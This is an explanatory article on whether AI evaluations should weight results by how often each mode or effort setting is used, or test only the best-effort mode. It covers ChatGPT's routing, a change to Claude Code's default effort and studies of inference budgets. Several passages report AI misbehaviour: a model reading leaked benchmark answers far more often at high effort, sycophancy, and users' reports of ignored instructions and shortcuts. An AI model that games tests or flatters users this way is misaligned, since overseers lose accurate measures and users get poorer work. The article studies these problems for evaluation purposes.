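# Should AI evaluations weight outputs by real usage or test the best-effort mode?

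## What does it mean to weight an evaluation by use?

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator puts together a set of prompts, runs the model on them, scores the outputs and reports a number, such as the share of answers that are correct or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. That number describes only the outputs in the test, but readers usually want to know about something larger, such as everything the model writes for its users or the worst output anyone could get from it.

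That step has become harder since developers began to offer the same model in several modes. A mode is a way of running a model that users or developers can select, such as fast, thinking, or several attempts in parallel. An assistant may answer a question in a second in one mode and work on it for minutes in another, and its test results can differ between the two. An evaluator can produce a usage-weighted result by averaging over the modes in proportion to each one's share of real outputs. Or the evaluator can test only the best-effort mode, which is the most deliberate setting the developer offers or the evaluator can arrange.

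### How one model comes to have several modes

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A conventional model begins its answer with the first token it writes, while a reasoning model first writes an intermediate text that works through the problem step by step. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses the term only in this sense and warns against taking it to mean that such models reason the way people do. The tokens of the intermediate text are called reasoning tokens. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay for these tokens but cannot see them. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, a single problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Reasoning tokens add to a model's inference compute, the computation it uses while answering.

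Models learn to work this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs during training. In the recipe Raschka describes, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program does not score the content of the intermediate text. Rewarding correct answers was enough for the model to start writing out explanations, backtracking and correcting its mistakes.

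An effort setting controls how much of this a model does before it finishes. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes how a developer can train one. A line at the top of the model's instructions states an effort number b between 1 and 100. For each training problem, the model writes a batch of responses at each of several effort numbers, and every response loses some of its reward for length:

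penalty = min{ C, k(b) × ℓ / L }, where k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C caps the deduction. The coefficient k(b) sets how heavily reasoning is penalized. It starts at k₀ for the lowest effort number in training, b_min, and falls to about 37% of its previous value each time the effort number increases by τ. Extra reasoning therefore has to improve the answer much more at a low effort number than at a high one to make up for the deduction. Training compares a response only with others at the same effort number, so the model learns a different balance of length against quality at each level.

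All of these modes use the same weights, the numbers that training fixes, and the developer switches between them by changing one line of the instructions. DeepSeek offers its customers three points on the scale: low (50, the middle of the scale), high (75) and max (100).

The difference in computation can be large. *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* reports the results of one drawing task at every setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 1,961 output tokens with reasoning off and 16,180 at max, although it used slightly more at medium than at high.

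Effort also changes how a model behaves when it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied only the effort, holding the tasks, prompts and surrounding software fixed. On software-repair tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average run grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4 as effort rose. Because of a leak in the benchmark, the correct repair could be found in the project's stored history. The model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. The study ran each task only once per setting, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

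Effort is only one way that modes arise, and OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in August 2025, shows several others. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on the release's testing and safeguards, lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Each had a mini version that took over once a user reached a usage limit, and developers could also use a still smaller "nano" model. A setting named gpt-5-thinking-pro ran gpt-5-thinking with parallel computation. Some of these are separate models, but to a person using ChatGPT they were modes of one product.

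A router, software that decides which model or mode answers a request, could choose for that person. It based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included users' own switches between models, so the mix of outputs could change even if the models stayed the same.

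A year later, OpenAI had changed the arrangement again. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that paying Plus and Pro users would get one model for both instant and deeper answers, with a slider for effort, while free users would get the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button. Developers can now turn "pro" on or off separately from the effort setting, so a model with six effort settings has, in principle, twelve ways to run.

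When neither the user nor a router chooses a mode or effort setting, the provider's default applies. Providers set different defaults. The *Reasoning* page in the manual for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the default as medium for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, high for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and max for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Mistral's reasoning models leave reasoning off by default. An evaluator who leaves the setting blank in Inspect gets the provider's default.

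Even finding out which effort setting is the default can take some care. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page gives the default for GPT-5.1 as none, whereas UK AISI lists it as medium. The setting's label also doesn't guarantee how much a model will reason. According to UK AISI, one DeepSeek model currently runs requests for low effort at high effort, and GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a ceiling, so an easy prompt may produce no reasoning tokens even at a high setting. *TaxoBench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, concludes that effort settings are not comparable across vendors. It logged the setting sent with each request and, wherever the provider reported it, the number of reasoning tokens used. That seems the least an evaluator should do before claiming to have tested a particular mode.

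### What a model can do and what it tends to do

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls the distinction between capability and propensity the most fundamental in AI evaluation. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when helped to do its best, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do in given circumstances. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which had the capability to write harmful text but usually refused to until it was given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

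There is some reason to use the best-effort mode for capability tests and usage weighting for propensity tests. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, names "maximal capability evaluations" as one distinct objective of safety testing, and a maximum is not an average over everyday outputs. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason why propensities are different. In its model, more of a capability always raises the chance of success on a task, but more of a propensity raises it only up to a point, since both too little and too much can do harm. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and an agent can miss it by being reckless or by being timid.

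It therefore makes sense to look for the top setting when measuring a capability, but a propensity may have no top setting. The evaluator measures a propensity as a rate over situations, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that the usual single score depends heavily on which situations the benchmark happens to mix together. They are referring to prompts, but the score must also depend on the mix of modes wherever conduct varies with effort, as it did in the software-repair runs.

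Still, an evaluator who knows whether a test is about capability or propensity does not yet know which outputs to count. Someone may want to know whether a free assistant can give correct tax advice in the mode that free users get, which is a capability question about ordinary use. And a tendency to take reckless shortcuts may matter most in a rarely used mode that runs unattended for hours.

### Two samples, not one

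Every output in an evaluation comes from a prompt and the mode that answered it. The evaluator samples both, and either can resemble real use when the other does not.

One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 used realistic prompts with a fixed mode. To measure factual errors, the company ran gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking separately on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Each result applies to only one variant, while the error rate across ChatGPT's answers also depends on how often the router sent people to each. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for the pro setting because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results strong proxies. That assumption about the pro mode may well be right, but using realistic prompts does not test it.

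The opposite case arises when a researcher runs competition mathematics through Inspect and leaves the effort setting blank. The researcher then tests the mode that many developers get, since they leave it blank too, but with prompts that are nothing like ordinary traffic. Prompts can also be unrepresentative on purpose. In red teaming, testers attack a model to make it misbehave. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that an evaluator who uses such attacks to estimate how common stereotyping is in typical use is likely to overestimate it vastly. Running the attacks in the default mode would not correct the overestimate.

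OpenAI came closest to realism on both counts when it measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users. On a fixed set of prompts resembling real traffic, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, 64% lower than the older GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI then sampled responses at random from live traffic and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. But the live measurement covered only gpt-5-main, which is one mode of the product.

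In real use, prompts and modes are correlated, because people save the slow mode for hard questions and routers do the same. If an evaluator runs one common set of prompts through every mode and weights the results by each mode's share of use, the average describes a hypothetical service in which the choice of mode is unrelated to the question. Sampling whole outputs from real traffic, each with its own prompt and mode, preserves the correlation.

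### An assistant with three modes

This example uses invented figures to show how much the choice can matter. An assistant gives 90% of its outputs in fast mode, 9% in thinking mode and 1% in max mode. An evaluator measures how often its answers are false and how often it succeeds at a dangerous task, such as a step in a cyberattack. The example treats the measured rates as exact.

| Mode | Share of outputs | False answers | Success on the dangerous task |
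|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 8% | 0% |
| Thinking | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Max | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Usage-weighted result | | 7.49% | 0.29% |
| Best-effort result | | 2% | 20% |

The usage-weighted rate of false answers is 0.90 × 8% + 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 2% = 7.49%. Out of a million outputs, 74,900 are false, and 72,000 of those come from fast mode. A developer who tested only max mode would report a rate of 2% and miss nearly all the false answers users receive.

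For the dangerous task the sum is 0.90 × 0% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.29%. The average is low because few people use max mode. That should not reassure anyone, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack can select max mode and succeed one time in five. The average would also drop to 0.19% if half of the max-mode traffic moved to fast mode, even though the model could still give an attacker the same help.

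All four numbers are correct, but they can be misread. Taking the best-effort 2% as the error rate users encounter would understate how often they get false answers. Taking the usage-weighted 0.29% as an attacker's chance of success would understate the danger.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a template that makes such slips easier to catch: an evaluation should "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". Disputes over a test tend to centre on the concept, such as what counts as a false answer or a dangerous success. In the invented case, everyone could agree on those definitions and still report either 2% or 7.49%, because they disagree about the population. Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, likewise argue that what a measurement means and how far it generalises depend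 partly on the population and how it is sampled. Any claim based on an evaluation should therefore state which population of outputs it covers. For a model with several modes, that means specifying the prompts, the modes that answer them and the proportions in which they occur together.

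## Which modes do people use, and who decides?

To compute a usage-weighted result, an evaluator needs to know how often the assistant answers in each mode. The most direct public figures come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A few days after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he posted that the share of free users using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, it had risen from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

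The Decoder article *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the rise to the router. Before GPT-5, people had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and Willison took the earlier figures as a sign of how few had ever done so. The number of people with hard questions presumably did not triple in a week, but OpenAI's software had started choosing the model for users.

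Altman's percentages are shares of users, not of outputs. Someone who sends 20 messages in a day and gets one answer from a reasoning model counts as a full user of reasoning models. If all of the 7% did that and sent as many messages as other people, reasoning models would answer only 0.35% of free users' messages. If they used only reasoning models and sent three times as many messages as other people, the figure would be about 18%. Both are consistent with what Altman wrote, so an evaluator can't turn the 7% into a weight for outputs.

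It was also an unusual week. In another post that Willison reproduced, Altman said the router had broken for part of the day before, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". OpenAI was also adjusting how the router chose between models. The models stayed the same throughout, so users were reacting to a change in which ones answered them.

### ChatGPT's changing defaults

OpenAI soon gave users back some of the choice. In August 2025 it added Auto, Fast and Thinking settings. Altman expected that "most users will want Auto", as The Decoder reported, and Auto left the choice to the router.

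Four months later OpenAI removed the router for most of the people who had it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates the change to a release note of 11 December. From then on, free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan, got answers from GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI told Wired that these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder, citing a source, reports that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and adds that routing more questions to them cost OpenAI money. These explanations could all be true. If free users went back to choosing as they had before August, the share using reasoning on a given day would have fallen from 7% to under 1%.

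The router had also been sending conversations that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI stopped this for free and Go users too, citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on safety benchmarks. For an evaluator, the change altered both the overall share of each mode and which model answered a particular kind of prompt.

Paying users kept automatic switching (Auto), but it became less prominent. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved Auto into a "Configure" menu, according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Auto stayed on for people whose last chat had used it.

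ChatGPT could switch to Thinking for a complex task even when the user had selected Instant, according to *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the model that became the default in May 2026. If the reasoning was brief, the screen might not show it. A survey asking people which mode they use would therefore miss some of the reasoning they got.

Thinking also had a default thinking time. OpenAI started Plus users on "Extended" and later moved them to the shorter "Standard". They could switch back, but TechRadar described the control as a "hidden setting" that appeared only when the user held the cursor over a menu item. ChatGPT saved the choice on the web but did not carry it over to the phone.

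The effort slider and the Think button followed in August 2026, when OpenAI also announced unlimited text chats for free users in the default mode. On 7 October, GPT-6 began to replace GPT-5.6 in the Chat part of the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Sol for paying users and the smaller GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users. A help page from later that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for free users, so OpenAI's pages conflict on which model most people get.

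According to the same help page, Plus users can set the slider to Instant, Medium or High, while Extra High and Pro require a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. Free and Go users have Instant and the Think button, and cannot use the strongest setting in Chat. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in October, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). A shift of one percentage point in the share of those users on a mode would be more than 12 million people.

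Usage limits also move people between modes. A subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who uses up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro drops automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. When someone reaches a Thinking limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model. An evaluator who assigned each subscriber to the mode they had selected would be wrong about the heaviest users, who reach the limits most often.

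In late November OpenAI began changing the limits again, merging the allowances for Chat and for Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks. It started with a small group of Pro subscribers and plans to extend the change more widely in December. 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式 两者共享使用额度* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that some subscribers fear they will get fewer uses of the advanced reasoning models for the same price. OpenAI expects most people to reach their limits no more often than before. Instant remains unlimited and does not draw on the shared allowance, which gives people a reason to use it for anything that doesn't clearly need more thought.

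Some recent changes make it harder to keep a list of modes. In October OpenAI warned that some Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium effort in Work's default presets instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light, which changes both the model and the effort level. GPT-6 can also begin its answer while it is still thinking, so a single reply may start like a fast one and end like a slow one. Free users alone have had at least five defaults since August 2025: GPT-5 with the router, GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. A usage-weighted result for ChatGPT therefore needs a date, because its weights may be accurate for only a few months.

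### The Claude Code episode

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic changed the default effort setting in Claude Code, its agent that reads, writes and runs software for programmers, and later published an account of the change. Anthropic had set the default to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that February. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. The long reasoning also used up users' token allowances.

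In Anthropic's tests, medium effort showed "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks", according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It also avoided the occasional very long waits. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained why in a message in the program.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see by adding a notice at startup and an effort selector on the screen. It also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thought. Most users still stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April and called the original change "the wrong tradeoff". By the time it published its account later that month, the default was extra-high for the newer Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

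Outside the company, the dispute was partly about whether users had known about the change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports complaints that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work, and that Anthropic had not drawn attention to the change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a pop-up had announced it. But Nolan notes that, at the time, Pro users of Cowork (Anthropic's product for office tasks) and the Claude desktop program could not change the default.

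It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the lower effort, because two other faults affected Claude Code that spring. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in some sessions kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write shorter replies reduced the quality of its code. One of Anthropic's tests showed a 3% drop from that instruction, but Anthropic gives no figure for the difference between high and medium effort.

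The complaints from before 26 March are therefore the better evidence, though they have problems too. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, described Claude shifting from reading files first to editing them straight away, but that shift began in late February, before the default changed. Cherny answered that the analysis had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning without reducing it. At least one critic, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude sloppy even with effort set to max, which a lower default cannot explain. Still, users reported a decline soon after 4 March, and Anthropic, which could see far more data than anyone else, decided to undo the change.

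In this episode, Anthropic in effect set the usage weights. An evaluator who weighted Claude Code's results by use would have put most of the weight on high in February and on medium in mid-March, even though most users had made no choice in between.

Usage shares don't establish what a typical user preferred, even though users could have switched back. People who keep whatever setting they find will produce a large share for any default, good or bad. The users who wrote to Anthropic said they would rather start from higher intelligence and turn the effort down for simple tasks, but they aren't a fair sample either, since they cared enough to write.

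The slight average loss in the internal tests may have been a large loss for some people. Suppose, hypothetically, that medium effort does as well as high on the easiest nine tasks in ten, but that on the hardest tenth the success rate falls from 70% to 50%. The average falls by only two percentage points, but a programmer who works entirely on the hard tasks sees failures rise from 30% to 50%. Anthropic does not say in its account whether the losses were spread this way, but Laurenzo complained specifically that Claude had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

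An outside tester could easily have missed the change. Claude Code chooses an effort level and sends it with each request, so its new default didn't change the one in Anthropic's developer API. Opus 4.6 therefore had one default in the API and another in the product people were complaining about. Anthropic's own everyday use and standard evaluations also failed to reproduce the reported problems at first. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and that it will test changes that might reduce the model's intelligence more broadly and release them gradually.

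### Half of all tokens

Reasoning seems to be used much more heavily on OpenRouter, a different kind of service that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models from many companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter and found that reasoning models handled a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 and more than half by late in the year.

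That half and Altman's 7% are not directly comparable, because they cover different people some months apart and measure different things. They therefore don't show that developers use reasoning seven times as much as the public. Aubakirova and colleagues classify each token by the model that handled it, so a request to a reasoning model counts in the same way at low effort as at the highest. They warn that their figure is not the share of reasoning tokens in the models' output.

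The token count includes prompts as well as model output. The average request had grown to more than 6,000 tokens of prompt and about 400 of output, so people or programs supplied roughly 94% of its tokens. Programming requests routinely contained over 20,000 tokens of prompt, and programming grew from about 11% of token volume in early 2025 to over 50% by the end of the period. The model with the most reasoning traffic was Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI built for coding. Some of the rise in reasoning may reflect programmers who submit long files and happen to prefer models like it.

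On OpenRouter, unlike ChatGPT, the customer selects the model that handles each request. But when the customer is a developer building an app, they also choose the model for the app's users, who may not know there was a choice.

### Counting users, messages, tokens or tasks

The same usage data can produce different weights depending on whether we count users, messages, tokens or tasks. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users on one day. Of these, 930 use only fast mode and send five messages each. The other 70 send ten messages each, three of them in thinking mode. That makes 5,350 messages, of which 210 go to thinking mode. A fast answer takes 300 tokens and a thinking answer 3,000, including the reasoning. People need five fast messages or two thinking ones to complete a task. As in the earlier example, 8% of fast answers and 3% of thinking answers are false.

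| Counting unit | Thinking mode's share | Usage-weighted rate of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users, each with equal weight | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Messages | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Completed tasks | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Tokens the model writes | 29.0% | 6.5% |

A company could truthfully announce that 7% of this assistant's users used thinking mode that day. That figure isn't in the table, and it can't serve as a weight because the same 70 people also used fast mode, so the two modes' shares of users would add up to 107%. To weight every user equally, the evaluator has to split each person's usage between the modes. The 70 users sent three tenths of their messages in thinking mode, which gives it a weight of 2.1% across all 1,000 users.

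The choice of unit changes the rate of false answers fairly little here because the two modes differ by only five percentage points. It would matter much more with a larger gap. If thinking mode took a reckless shortcut in 20% of its outputs and fast mode never did, the usage-weighted shortcut rate would be 0.8% by messages and 5.8% by tokens.

Each unit fits a different purpose. To estimate how many false answers an assistant gives in a day, the evaluator should count messages. To measure the typical person's experience, the evaluator should weight each user equally so that a few very heavy users don't dominate the result. Tokens are a good unit for cost and computation but a poor one for factual errors, because a false answer is no more false when the model reasoned longer before giving it.

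Completed tasks may come closest to what people care about, but they are the hardest to count. Logs record messages and tokens automatically, but they seldom show whether someone left because the job was done or because they gave up. People may also need fewer messages in the slower mode, in which case counting messages understates how much work they finish with it.

Agents make the problem worse, since one instruction can start hours of work. An update in October allowed GPT-6 Pro to run several agents on different parts of a task at once, and a count of messages would treat all of that as one output. Counting every call to the model would instead give too much weight to high-effort runs. Successful runs in the software-repair tests took nearly twice as many calls at the highest effort as at the lowest, so if half of such tasks ran at each, the highest would get about two thirds of the weight.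 The number of actions or hours may be the right measure of exposure to the risk that an agent does something harmful, but the number of jobs is the right measure for the chance that a user's job goes wrong.

An evaluator filling in such a table for a real product would need figures that are missing from the public accounts. OpenAI's help pages list the thinking levels each plan allows, but not what share of messages each level answers or how often free users press Think. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for fast mode, describing Instant as "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic writes that "most users" kept medium effort, which could mean 55% or 95%. None of these sources breaks down completed tasks by mode or shows which kinds of prompt go to which mode.

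That last breakdown would be the most useful, since prompts and modes are correlated. Privacy need not prevent a company from publishing it. OpenRouter uses a program to sort about 0.25% of prompts by topic, all from customers who agreed to this in return for lower prices. Aubakirova and colleagues received the categories but never saw the text. A developer could use the same method to publish a table of topics by effort setting, with the number of messages and tokens in each cell.

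## How much does performance change with effort?

If an assistant performed equally well in every mode, how often people used each mode would not affect its average score. To measure the differences, some researchers change the token budget, the total number of tokens a model may use on a task before the evaluator stops it, and keep the effort setting the same. Others change the effort setting. The gains range from none to a rise in one model's success rate from zero at one setting to more than a quarter at another.

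### Larger budgets at one effort setting

In June 2026, UK AISI published a detailed study of inference budgets, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues). It tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also reused results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered up to ten models, including some of these six.

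The study ran every Opus model at extra-high effort and every GPT model at high effort. It therefore measures how much further a model already set to think hard can get if the evaluator lets it keep working, not the difference between a fast mode and a thinking mode.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
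| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (health conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

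Each model attempted each task ten times. Whenever the working text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and a second model ended the run if several answers in a row were essentially the same.

The two large gains are rough averages, because they varied widely between models. The reported spread is about 11 points for FrontierMath and 10 for Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the gains themselves. There were only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so each one is worth more than eight points.

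The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on where the measurement starts. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of the usual range, which on Terminal-Bench corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of the same research, starts lower and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. The two results are compatible because most of the improvement came below the most generous published limits.

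On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Health questions are presumably far more common in ordinary use than research mathematics, so the 12 points on FrontierMath are a poor guide to what most people would gain from a larger token budget. None of the models ran in a fast mode, so we can't tell from these results whether one is good enough for health questions.

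Cybersecurity scores were still rising at very large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having levelled off if it gained less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that about 8% of the exercises were solved only after 10 million or more tokens. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

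### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. It has checked this only for cybersecurity and software tasks. Where the pattern holds, a fixed token limit is most likely to cut agents off on the longest tasks, which tend to be the ones only newer models can solve.

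Suppose an older model finishes everything it can do within 1 million tokens, while a newer one needs 5 million for its hardest successes. A test that stops at 1 million gives the older model its full score but understates the newer one's ability. Something like this happened on FrontierMath, where Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early and the later models generally kept improving with more tokens.

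McFadyen and colleagues separated three ways in which a newer model can be better than earlier ones: it may solve tasks they could not, solve the same tasks more consistently, or solve them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on five, but they used clearly fewer tokens on only four. If they had improved mainly by using fewer tokens, a tight token budget would have made them look better than they were.

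The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon in cybersecurity as the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in time horizon was around 60% steeper at the larger budget.

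Newer models don't gain more from every kind of extra computation, though. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget across ten separate attempts and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse this way than with one long attempt. Evaluators cannot assume that a parallel mode will show a model's best performance.

### When the model is told that it is right

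In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first success. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with that feedback and 12.7 without it. The other three benchmarks showed no clear effect on success.

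A person who asks an assistant a hard question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't keep telling the model to try again until it is correct. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the work, as with code that can be run or a formal proof. A programmer with good tests can give much the same feedback, but a patient asking about a symptom can't.

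Even the runs without feedback got more credit than a user would give them. A run counted as solved if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

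Splitting the budget across ten parallel attempts raised the average on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, but to benefit, a user would have to recognise the good answer among the ten. A small pilot suggested that having a model choose the answer could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks. To estimate what people receive from a parallel mode, an evaluator should therefore score the answer that the product selects.

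### Changing the effort setting

Sun and colleagues changed the effort setting itself. They tested eight models on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. These are the success rates, in percent, of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
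|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Sol, GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Luna, GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Sol, SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
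| Luna, SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |

On the mathematics problems, most of Sol's improvement came from turning reasoning on, since it already solved nearly everything at low effort. Luna kept improving up to the highest setting, so Sol's lead shrank from 21 points at low effort to three at extra-high. Someone who saw only the extra-high scores might conclude that Luna, the cheaper model, was almost as good at mathematics, even though it scored just 25% with reasoning off.

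On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra-high, but Sol also read leaked repairs much more often at high effort. On the corrected version, which removes those repairs, its success rate was 59.1% at both effort levels. The apparent benefit of more effort on this benchmark came largely from the leak, although with 44 tasks these figures are uncertain by about 14 points either way.

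None of the GPT or Claude results cover the best-effort mode, because Sun and colleagues tested those models only up to the extra-high effort setting. Testing them at max would have cost too much. On SWE-Bench Pro they also followed the benchmark's rule that a run costing more than $5 counts as a failure, which can only lower the scores of the more expensive settings.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

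Average scores don't show that results on individual tasks can get better or worse as effort increases. On Terminal-Bench, Sol at extra-high effort solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

Sun and colleagues ran each Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro task only once per setting, and they warn that some of the reversals are chance. The reversals therefore need not mean that more thought made the model worse at those tasks. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of 89 tasks at either of two settings would, on average, pass at the lower setting and fail at the higher one on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of them, or about 14 tasks, and it would also gain about 14. Chance alone could easily produce Sol's eight losses and five gains.

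Sun and colleagues examined public results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if a model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four runs at the higher one. Every model lost at least one task at each step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve between high and extra-high. But these reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that higher effort systematically makes models less likely to solve particular tasks.

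The gains in the averages are better established, especially for mathematics, where each problem had ten attempts. But the highest effort setting did not always score best. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 80.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73.0% at max, and Thinking Machines' Inkling did best on that benchmark with reasoning off. These differences could be noise too, but an evaluator who wants a model's best performance should test more than the top setting.

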